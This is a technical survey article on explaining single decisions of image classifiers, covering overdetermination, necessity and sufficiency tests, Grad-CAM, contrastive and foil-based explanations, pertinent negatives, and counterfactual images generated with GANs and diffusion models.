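# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of image classifiers, and the problem of overdetermination

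## Explaining a single decision of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives each class on a fixed list a classification probability, a number between 0 and 1. Explaining one of its decisions means finding which parts of the picture produced that number. For example, a classifier might give "pleural effusion", which is fluid around the lung, a probability of 0.98 for a chest X-ray with two separate patches of fluid. Covering either patch alone would lower the probability only to 0.97, but covering both would lower it to 0.04.

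Covering either patch alone barely changes the result, but covering both produces nearly all of the possible change. This makes it hard to say which patch caused the result.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (a common size) as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a function from such lists to classification probabilities. The function is usually a neural network, and its developers have adjusted millions of internal numbers until its outputs on example pictures mostly match the correct labels. The function then stays fixed, so the same picture always gives the same probabilities. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes CheXNet, an early chest X-ray classifier with 121 layers that covers 14 findings.

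People usually want a decision as well as a probability, so they apply a rule, such as labelling the X-ray diseased if the probability is at least 0.5, or picking the class with the highest probability. Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The rule divides that space into one region for each outcome, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet. The invented X-ray lies inside the "diseased" region. Covering only one patch moves it to another point in that region, while covering both moves it across the boundary.

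A description of the whole decision boundary would explain the whole classifier, but it is hard to produce. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines the exact region for an outcome as the set of all inputs whose output falls in a given range, but seeks only a simpler region that agrees with the outcome with high probability.

Most work on images seeks only a local explanation, which concerns one picture. The opposite is a global explanation, though usage varies. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation global if it covers an entire class, whereas *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls that "semi-local" and keeps "global" for the complete logic of the model. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts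 a heat map of a suspected tumour in one patient with a ranked list of the features that matter most over a whole dataset. The puzzle of the two patches is local, because a ranked list might put fluid at the top without showing which patch mattered in this patient's X-ray.

A picture has too many pixels to test one by one, and a single pixel means little, so many methods first divide the picture into segments, regions whose effect they can test separately or in combination. A perturbed image is a copy of the picture with some of the segments replaced, since they cannot be left empty. Black, grey and blur are common replacements, but each can itself affect the classifier's output. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) points out that a plain green patch may count as evidence of grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". From the classifier's outputs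 on many perturbed images, a method can work out a score for each segment. A picture coloured by these scores is called a saliency map, or heat map. Other methods produce saliency maps without perturbing the picture.

### Take it away, or keep it alone

There are two basic tests of a region. The necessity test takes the region away, leaves the rest of the picture as it was, and checks whether the result changes. The sufficiency test keeps the region, replaces everything else, and checks whether the result stays. For the invented X-ray they might come out like this:

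| Region | Probability with the region replaced | Probability with only the region kept |
|---|---|---|
| Left patch | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Right patch | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Both patches | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Each patch fails the necessity test but passes the sufficiency test. Someone who tests only for necessity, one patch at a time, will report that nothing in the X-ray matters. Someone who tests only for sufficiency will find that the left patch is sufficient and may stop there, never learning about the right one.

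The opposite disagreement is also possible. If a classifier gave a high probability only when an image showed both fluid and the outline of the ribs, removing either would lower the probability, but neither alone would be enough to make it high.

Researchers noticed this early but have never settled on names for the two regions. Dabkowski and Gal call them the "smallest sufficient region" and the "smallest destroying region". *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) uses "supporting" and "deletion" regions for much the same pair, and *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) uses "evidential" and "susceptive" ones. The 2021 paper gives the example of a picture of two dogs. One dog may be enough to keep the class "dog", so the smallest region to keep need not include the other, while the smallest region to remove has to include at least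 part of each. Dabkowski and Gal found the same thing in a photograph of seals. The region to keep was tiny, with little more than part of one whiskered face, and the classifier still gave "seal" over 90%. The region to remove was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for seals.

The tests are logically connected. If removing a region changes the result, the rest of the picture cannot contain a region that is enough by itself, so the removed region must have overlapped every region that is enough. That is why the necessity test on the X-ray succeeds only when it removes part of both patches. The argument assumes, however, that once a region is enough, adding more of the original picture never undoes the result. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove the overlap for classifiers with this property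 and show that real ones lack it. In their example, ResNet50, a widely used network, classifies a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug" with a score of 0.46. A small set of pixels is enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more from the same photograph (the paper gives the number once as 10 and once as 20) changes the class to "eft", a young newt. Adding all the remaining pixels changes it back to "ladybug".

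The explanation also depends on how we define "the result stays". In another of Kelly and Chockler's pictures, ResNet50 gives "washbasin" a probability of 0.6. A very small region keeps "washbasin" as the top class, but at only 0.04, which is hard to accept as a reproduction of the original decision. They therefore let the user require a region to keep at least a chosen fraction of the original probability. The region that then passes both tests reaches 0.757, higher than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must be lowering the probability. Without that region, the network classifies the photograph as "toilet seat".

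*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) drops the question of class and measures distances instead. The sufficiency gap of a region is the distance between the original output and the average output when only that region stays fixed. The necessity gap is the distance between the average output without the region and a baseline, the average output when nothing stays fixed. The method then looks for a small region that minimises

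α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each test counts. Take the figures for the X-ray, a baseline of 0.03, and α = 0.5. The left patch has a sufficiency gap of 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02 and a necessity gap of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, for a total of 0.48. Both patches together have gaps of 0 and 0.01, for a total of 0.005, and win easily.

This answer seems right, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs both patches or whether either one is enough. Suppose a second classifier requires both patches and gives 0.04 whenever either is missing. The left patch then has a sufficiency gap of 0.94 and a necessity gap of 0.01, for a total of 0.475 with α at 0.5, and the two patches together again score 0.005. The method therefore gives the same answer, by almost the same margin, for both classifiers. Moving α to either end of its range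 reveals the difference. When only sufficiency counts, a single patch is enough for the first classifier but not for the second, and the reverse is true when only necessity counts. Telling the two classifiers apart therefore requires running both tests separately, on each patch as well as the pair.

### Gradients, perturbations and generated images

Methods for explaining a single decision fall roughly into three families.

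The first uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output would change if some number inside the network changed very slightly. The best-known gradient method is *Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture.

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values where some pattern occurs.
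2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score (the raw score, before the network converts it into a probability) with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set any negative total to zero. Stretched over the picture, the resulting grid is the saliency map.

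With two maps weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where the maps have the values 3 and 1 gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. A cell with the values 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show only what raises the chosen class's score, and negative cells probably belong to other classes.

This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it is very fast, but the result is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper limitation of the whole family of methods: gradients measure local sensitivity, which is not necessarily causal contribution. Covering a patch of fluid is a large change,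 but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even at a patch that matters.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, divide a picture into square patches and repeatedly mix information among them. A further problem is that they have no feature maps of the kind Grad-CAM needs, so anyone who applies it to them must choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks, most of which do not fully explain how they do so.

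Perturbation methods form the second family. They run the classifier on perturbed images and compare the outputs, so they apply the two tests directly. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) looks for the smallest area whose blurring suppresses the class. Others, including LIME and the methods based on Shapley values, turn the outputs into an importance score for each segment. These methods don't need access to the inside of the network, which helps when a company keeps its model secret, but they can take a long time. Twenty segments allow 1,048,576 different perturbed images, so practical methods try only some of them. Chockler and colleagues' perturbation tool, ReX, is relatively quick. The version that Kelly and Chockler extended took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and about 16 on a transformer.

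The third group of methods generates a new picture that the classifier puts in a different class. *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) shows an X-ray to which the classifier assigns a probability of 1 for pleural effusion, next to a generated healthy version with a probability of 0. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), most such methods rely on a separate image-generating network, which can make it hard to tell whether the new picture reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's biases.

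The recent counts of which methods people use come from medicine, and the mix may well be different in other fields. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 studies found in April and May 2026. These studies used explanation methods 76 times in total, 36 of them Grad-CAM, and the review lists no method based on generated images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* covers 32 studies, of which 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method, two used a method based on Shapley values, alone or with other methods, and one used generated explanations.

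The most popular method, then, runs neither of the two tests. It is possible to add them afterwards. Kelly and Chockler took the ranking of pixels that each of several tools produced and used it to look for regions that pass the sufficiency test. With ReX's ranking the region averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the picture, and with LIME's about 14%. With Grad-CAM's it was 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,465 on the transformer, which is some 60% of the picture. (Both researchers also work on ReX, so this was not a neutral contest.)

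## Contrastive explanation: why this class rather than another

The necessity test counts any change of class equally, whether covering part of a photograph of a beagle changes the output to "foxhound" or to "toaster". People who ask about a decision usually have a narrower question. Someone who asks why the output was "beagle" probably wants to know why it wasn't another breed of dog.

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative that did not happen. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil.

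### Where the idea comes from

The best-known illustration concerns the bank robber Willie Sutton. In White and colleagues' telling, a priest (a journalist in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation*, 2018) asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story to argue that we never explain a state of affairs by itself, only relative to a definite set of alternatives.

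At about the same time, Bas van Fraassen described each why-question as having a topic, P, and a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes P. The asker assumes that P is true and the other alternatives are false. A good answer must be true and relevant to the topic.

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton points out that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet normally only the spark explains it. To pick out the relevant cause, his 1990 difference condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual history of not-Q. Oxygen fails because it is also present when nothing burns. David Lewis had proposed a similar condition, that the explanation cite an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University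 invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Lewis compares the actual history with an imagined one, whereas Lipton looks only at what actually happened. Similarly, some image methods compare the evidence for two classes within one picture, while others compare the picture with an imagined picture of the foil class.

James Woodward, whose theory White and colleagues adopt, agrees that every causal explanation is contrastive but requires more than a single difference. He says an explanation must show which factors the outcome depends on and how it depends on them, which requires an equation that also gives what would have happened under other conditions. For the X-ray with two patches of fluid, knowing what happens when both are covered isn't enough to work out what happens when only one is. A suitable equation would give both results.

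Computer scientists met these ideas mainly through Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which covers more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thinks its most important finding is perhaps that explanations are contrastive. *Contrastive Explanation* then builds Lipton's condition into structural causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on others. It distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "why P but Q?", where both happened in different cases, such as why a classifier called this X-ray diseased but last week's healthy. Miller notes that some intensive-care clinicians in one study wanted to see past patients with similar presentations but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Research on explainable AI, he adds, had largely neglected such requests.

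### Does every classification need a foil?

The argument that an explanation of a classification must be contrastive goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who asks why an image received class P is asking why it received P rather than some foil Q.
2. To answer, we have to cite something that favoured P over Q.
3. The evidence for P, which is what an ordinary saliency map displays, may favour Q just as much.
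4. So an explanation has to take the foil into account.

*Contrastive Explanation* uses the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a crow. One could explain the label by pointing to the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But if the question is "why a crow instead of a magpie?", most of that list is useless, because magpies have beaks and feathers too. The difference in colour is a much better answer.

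Some invented numbers show how this works, with the blackbird, a smaller bird with a yellow beak, as a second foil. Suppose each feature adds the following amounts to the raw score of each class:

| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Blackbird | Crow minus magpie | Crow minus blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers and wings | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black plumage | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
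| Heavy black beak | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

An ordinary explanation of "crow" would put feathers and wings first, but these don't explain why the classifier chose "crow" over "magpie" or "blackbird". Plumage colour accounts for most of the lead over "magpie" but none of the lead over "blackbird", which comes entirely from the beak.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard method, to explain a trained network's outputs for "zebra" and "elephant" on a photograph containing both animals. The method produced the same map for each class, with both animals highlighted. The paper's contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

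The philosopher Dennis Temple objected to the second premise, arguing that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a longer sentence. In a classifier that picks a single class, "crow and not magpie" is true whenever "crow" is, so on this reading the foil would add nothing. Lipton replied that explaining "P and not Q" would take a full account of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the asker wants. The crow example supports Lipton, because the two foils call for different answers even though the decision is the same.

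The first premise is the weak one. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification of questions Miller reports, list plain-fact questions ("why does this object have this property?") separately from contrastive ones, and Gijsbers (2018) treats it as debatable whether the things we explain are contrastive at all. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on marks that a hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays may want to know everything the output depended on, with no particular alternative in mind. One could save the premise by making "not P" the foil, but that would make it nearly trivial. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the foil people have in mind is only part of "not P". For example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank the water rather than nothing, but not why he drank it rather than tea.

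Miller's evidence also concerns how people explain things to one another. It is a good reason to expect most users to have a foil in mind, but it cannot show that an explanation without one is defective, so "must" in the conclusion is too strong.

Even when there is a foil, people often don't state it, so the program has to guess it. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible foils for each decision. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) suggests the second most likely class as a default. That is sensible when two bird species score almost equally, but a doctor may have expected a disease that the classifier ranked fifth. If the program guesses wrong, its explanation can be accurate and still not answer the person's question.

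Machine-learning papers use "contrastive" to mean different things. Some methods compare the predicted class with a named foil, some look for what is missing from a picture, and some look for any change that would alter the class. According to *Contrastive Explanation*, most papers that answer "why not?" questions do not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil.

### Comparing the class with a named foil

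The simplest approach is the subtraction in the table. It explains the margin, which is the score for "crow" minus the score for the foil, instead of the raw score for "crow". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM in a related way, replacing the gradient of the class score with the gradient of a loss between the predicted class and the foil. The remaining steps are almost unchanged.

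Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, deal with many foils at once. They subtract a weighted average of the explanations for all the other classes:

contrastive score for P = score for P − Σ αₛ × (score for s),

where s runs over the other classes, and αₛ is the probability of s divided by the total probability of all classes except P. For the crow, the weights are 0.27 for "magpie" and 0.73 for "blackbird". Plumage gets 2.0 − (0.27 × −1.0 + 0.73 × 2.0) = 0.81, and the beak gets 1.96.

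Two older schemes do worse. Subtracting only the strongest rival, "blackbird", gives plumage a score of zero, even though plumage helped to rule out "magpie". Subtracting a plain average gives plumage and beak 1.5 each, but with many classes the rivals' contributions largely cancel out. On a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird, Wang and Wang found that the plain average left the Grad-CAM map almost unchanged.

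The weighted version is also easy to compute. A network turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. If p is the probability of P and pₛ is the probability of a rival s, then p rises at the rate p(1 − p) as P's raw score rises, and falls at the rate p × pₛ as the rival's score rises. The second rate divided by the first is αₛ. For most gradient methods, explaining the probability instead of the raw score therefore gives the weighted contrast, up to a constant factor, in a single backward pass.

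Wang and Wang illustrate the effect with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave the correct species a probability of 0.221 and "northern fulmar" 0.731. They blurred the areas identified as counting against "albatross", which should raise its probability. The probability fell below 0.05 when the areas came from ordinary Grad-CAM, but rose to 0.835 when they came from the contrastive version.

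They repeated this kind of test on photographs where the second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1, measuring only how the probability was split between the top two classes. In the bird photographs, the second-ranked class had an average share of 0.290. Blurring everything except the areas that favour that class raised its share to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.776 with the contrastive version.

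Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, redid the experiment and got 0.461 and 0.759. They also applied the method to vision transformers. But they found an error in one of the original equations, and their saliency maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because the original paper doesn't describe how its maps were drawn. The numerical result looks more solid than the maps. Wang and Wang themselves acknowledge that explanations of the raw score locate the object better.

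Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, argue that subtraction isn't enough. They work with methods that compare the picture with a baseline, often an all-black image. One of these, integrated gradients, goes like this:

1. Change the baseline into the picture gradually, in a straight line.
2. At each point on the way, compute the gradient of the class score for every pixel.
3. Average the gradients for each pixel and multiply by the difference between its value in the picture and in the baseline.

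If the picture shows an apple and the foil is "orange", the score for "orange" probably stays near zero all the way from the black image to the picture, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. This doesn't contradict Wang and Wang, whose blurring tests used only pictures in which the second class also had a substantial score.

GANMEX therefore replaces the black baseline with a realistic picture of the foil class that is as close as possible to the original. It trains an image generator to produce this picture, using the classifier to check whether the result belongs to the foil class. Because of step 3, any pixel with the same value in both pictures gets a score of exactly zero, so the explanation leaves out whatever the apple and the orange share. For a handwritten 0 with 6 as the foil, the generated picture keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits have, erases the top right and closes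 the lower loop.

Shih and colleagues tested this on pictures made by pasting objects onto background scenes, so that two classes could share an object or a scene. They divided the average importance of the shared area by that of the area that differed, so lower is better. The black baseline scored 1.591 overall and GANMEX 0.747. When only the scene differed, however, GANMEX scored 1.027. It still gave the shared object slightly more importance per pixel than the scene, which was the only thing separating the two classes. (The black baseline scored 2.440.)

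More recent work compares concepts instead of pixels. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts ten recurring visual patterns from a network's internal activity on a class such as "beagle". It then uses integrated gradients to give each pattern a score, which is its share of the margin between "beagle" and a foil. A positive score means the pattern favours "beagle", and a negative score means it favours the foil.

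When the foil was "English foxhound", one pattern that was very important for "beagle" in general mattered much less, because it raised the scores of both classes. Another pattern favoured "foxhound". When the foil was "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog that the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the patterns clearly favoured "beagle". Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two patterns that ranked highest for a contrast moved the margin more than removing two random ones. The contrastive ranking's advantage over ordinary importance rankings was clearest for patterns that favour the foil. However, the patterns come from the predicted class, so a feature that only foxhounds have may not be among the ten.

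There is less evidence on whether contrastive explanations help people. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that contrastive maps made users significantly more confident than standard maps did, but users can become more confident without understanding more.

### What is missing from the picture

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms present fit both diseases, so the diagnosis depends on the missing ones. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the medical term "pertinent negative" for something whose absence is necessary for the result. A "pertinent positive" is a minimal set of things whose presence is enough for the result, much like a sufficient region.

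In one example, a network correctly classifies a handwritten 3. Adding a small horizontal line at the top would change the network's answer to 5, so the absence of that line is part of why it classifies the image as a 3. A method that scores only the ink already on the page could not show this.

To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for an addition δ to the picture x that makes the following total as small as possible:

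c × (lead of the original class) + β × (sum of the sizes of the changes) + (sum of their squares) + γ × (how unrealistic x + δ looks).

The constants c, β and γ set the weights of the terms. The lead is the original class's score minus that of its strongest rival, and the method stops rewarding further reductions once the rival is ahead by a chosen amount. The second and third terms keep the addition small. The last term measures the error when an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical pictures, rebuilds x + δ. This search may only add to the picture, while the search for a pertinent positive may only keep parts of what is there.

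The foil is whichever class the search reaches with the smallest change to the image, rather than one the user chooses. For a 3, it may well be a 5. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* argues that pertinent negatives are therefore useful only when the classes resemble each other, as a 3 and a 5 do. It is hard to say what a ladybug lacks that a washbasin has.

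Adding features to an image requires defining which pixel values count as empty. This is simple for white ink on a black background, where black is empty. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value as empty, so an explanation of a beach scene might count the sand as empty.

### Any other class will do

In logic-based work, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the class if they are free to take other values while the rest stay fixed. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. This definition names no foil. They call it the basic kind, and they call a version that requires a particular new class "targeted".

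To compute these sets, they translate the classifier into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that checks whether any combination of values satisfies them. For a targeted explanation with "magpie" as the foil, the procedure starts with every feature free and the class set to "magpie". It then fixes each feature in turn at its original value, and frees it again if "magpie" is no longer possible. The features that have to stay free are the explanation.

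Ignatiev and colleagues also prove a link with sufficiency. They call a set of features sufficient if it guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. The smallest sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every basic contrastive explanation, and the basic contrastive explanations are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every smallest sufficient set. If each patch on the X-ray is a feature that is either visible or covered, the only contrastive explanation is the pair of patches, so the smallest sufficient sets are the left patch alone and the right patch alone. The link fails for a named foil, because guaranteeing "crow" means ruling out every other class as well as "magpie".

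In one experiment, a classifier made of small decision trees was trained to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the picture could flip the decision. The generator often left a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had come to rely on them.

These guarantees are hard to obtain for large networks. Kelly and Chockler consider logic-based methods unsuitable for image classifiers because computing the explanations efficiently requires a linear or monotonic model. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by erasing concepts from a network's internal representation instead of changing pixels. The paper assumes that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original class, and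 offers some experimental support for this. Under that assumption, checking each candidate set takes only one run of the network's final stage.

For some correctly classified photographs of ships, keeping the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the class. For others, erasing "bay" together with the evidence against "countryside" changed the class, even though none of these three concepts is part of a ship.

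## Counterfactual images and the replacement of image regions

Removing part of an image, such as a patch of fluid in an X-ray or the harbour in a photograph of a ship, requires putting something in its place. Some methods treat the new content as the explanation, because it shows how the image would have had to look for the classifier to give a different result. Other methods replace the region only to remove the old content, so the new content is a possible source of error.

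### The nearest input with a different result

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the result to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. An income of £1 million would also have been enough, so they look for the "closest possible world", the one where the smallest change leads to a different result.

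To find it, they keep the classifier fixed and search for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the new input, f(x′) is the classifier's output for x′, y′ is the output we want, and d is a distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a difference between f(x′) and y′, and the search raises λ until the two are close enough. The routines that train neural networks can also do this search by adjusting the input instead of the network.

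The choice of d affects which features change. Suppose the output is 0.5a + 0.4b, where a and b measure how visible two features are. Both are now 1, and the output has to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. If d adds up the sizes of the changes, the solution with the smallest d lowers a by 0.8 and leaves b alone. If d adds up their squares, it lowers a by 0.49 and b by 0.39, because squaring makes one large change add more to d than two moderate ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the sizes, since a change to one or two variables is easier to understand. They also divide each change by the variable's typical spread.

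They show why the scaling matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student with a predicted score of 0.17, they asked what would have made the score 0, the average. With plain squared distances, the counterfactual lowered the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and hardly changed the entrance exam score. After scaling, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and the exam score from 39 to 34. For another student, the unscaled search produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

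A counterfactual image is a picture changed only as much as needed for the classifier to put it in another class. Researchers usually also want it to be close to the original, sparse (few things change) and plausible (it could pass for a real picture). For the X-ray with two patches of fluid, the counterfactual would have to remove both patches.

These requirements can conflict. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision might be a faint alteration to a combination of unrelated pixels, but a definite change to the mouth alone would be easier to understand. They also warn against valuing realism for its own sake, because a crude image is more useful than a realistic one if only the crude image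 reveals that the classifier relies on the background.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a beagle "toaster" after a change that no one can see. The change is small and alters the class, but nobody would learn from it what separates beagles from toasters.

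Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are very close ideas. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a standard way of making adversarial examples, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, which they call "a counterfactual by a different name". They say the two differ in practice because work on adversarial examples tends to favour tiny changes to many pixels, and the results seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. In 2017 they thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for photographs until researchers could describe that space better.

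Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in meaning. Most people understand what it means to earn £15,000 more, but a slightly bluer pixel means nothing to them. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that they also differ formally, in their relation to the true label and in how strictly the new input must be close to the original. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual image may be classified correctly, as when a face is changed to smile and the output is "smiling". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating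 the two are equivalent.

The true label doesn't always determine whether a counterfactual image is a good explanation. If a classifier changes its answer from "cow" to "camel" when someone replaces the grass with sand, it is wrong, but the edited image is still a very good explanation. It seems more important that the classifier responds to sand in general rather than to an accidental feature of this one image.

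Bender and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier's output can have local quirks even among realistic pictures. Most methods allow only realistic pictures to try to avoid adversarial examples, but a search for the smallest change may well exploit one of these quirks. Their method therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier, follows the copy's gradients, and stops when the original classifier changes its decision. It also looks for several different counterfactuals. If the first removes a bow tie, the next must leave the bow tie alone and change something else, such as a hat.

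### Borrowing regions from another photograph

The new content can come from a real picture of the foil class. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) swaps in regions from such a picture to explain, for example, why a network classifies a photograph as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant.

1. Choose a photograph that the network classifies as a red-faced cormorant.
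2. Run both photographs through the convolutional layers. In the bird experiments, this gives each photograph a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers in every cell.
3. Copy one cell of the cormorant's grid over one cell of the auklet's, run the remaining layers, and record the probability of "cormorant". Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells.
4. Keep the swap that raises the probability most. If the class hasn't changed, look for another swap.

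In their example, the best swap involves the beaks. The procedure may miss the smallest set of swaps, because that set may not include the best single swap.

On photographs of 200 bird species, changing the class took an average of 7.4 swaps when the foil was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the second photograph with another of the same foil species, the method picked the same cell of the original 78% of the time. This fell to 42% when they used a different foil species. The explanation therefore depends more on the foil than on the particular photograph, as a contrastive explanation should.

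The swaps happen inside the network, however, and the mixed grid may not correspond to any actual photograph. Goyal and colleagues paste pieces of the photographs together only as an illustration. Some of these composites look sensible, but in one the second bird's long legs replace the first bird's head. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) develops the approach by using several photographs of the foil class at once, which are usually easy to obtain.

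### Generating the new picture

Other methods create the new content with a generative model, a network that produces pictures resembling its training data. Many of the earlier ones used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network turns a list of numbers into a picture, a second tries to distinguish these pictures from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. GANMEX uses a GAN to make a realistic baseline of the foil class. StylEx searches the numbers that control a GAN's pictures for visual attributes that affect the classifier's decision. *Making Heads or Tails* notes that several early generative methods were limited to small-scale problems because realistic pictures were difficult to produce.

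Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To edit a photograph, the method adds enough noise to hide the details but not the layout, then removes the noise in small steps while pushing the picture towards the new class. DiME, the first counterfactual method of this kind, was slow because the classifier needs a clean picture as input. At every step, DiME ran all the remaining noise removal to produce one.

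Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, replace this inner run with a quick estimate and restrict the edit to a small area. Turning a serious face into a smiling one goes like this:

1. Add noise. A pixel with value x becomes √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε, where ε is random noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The edit begins at step 60 on a scale of 200.
2. Take the current clean version of the picture, which at first is the original. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss for "smile", and mark the top 5% as the outer area. The top half of those pixels form the inner area (a quarter of them for higher-resolution faces). Enlarge both areas slightly.
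3. Inside the outer area, remove one step of noise and push the pixels towards a lower total of three terms: the loss for "smile", the difference in appearance from the original, and the pixel-by-pixel difference. Everywhere else, use the original picture with the right amount of noise.
4. Estimate the clean picture directly, as (z − √(1 − ᾱ) × ε̂) / √ᾱ, where z is the noisy value and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise.
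5. Paste the inner area of this estimate into the original. The result is the new clean version. Go back to step 2 until no noise is left.

If the class still hasn't changed, the method starts again with more weight on the first term.

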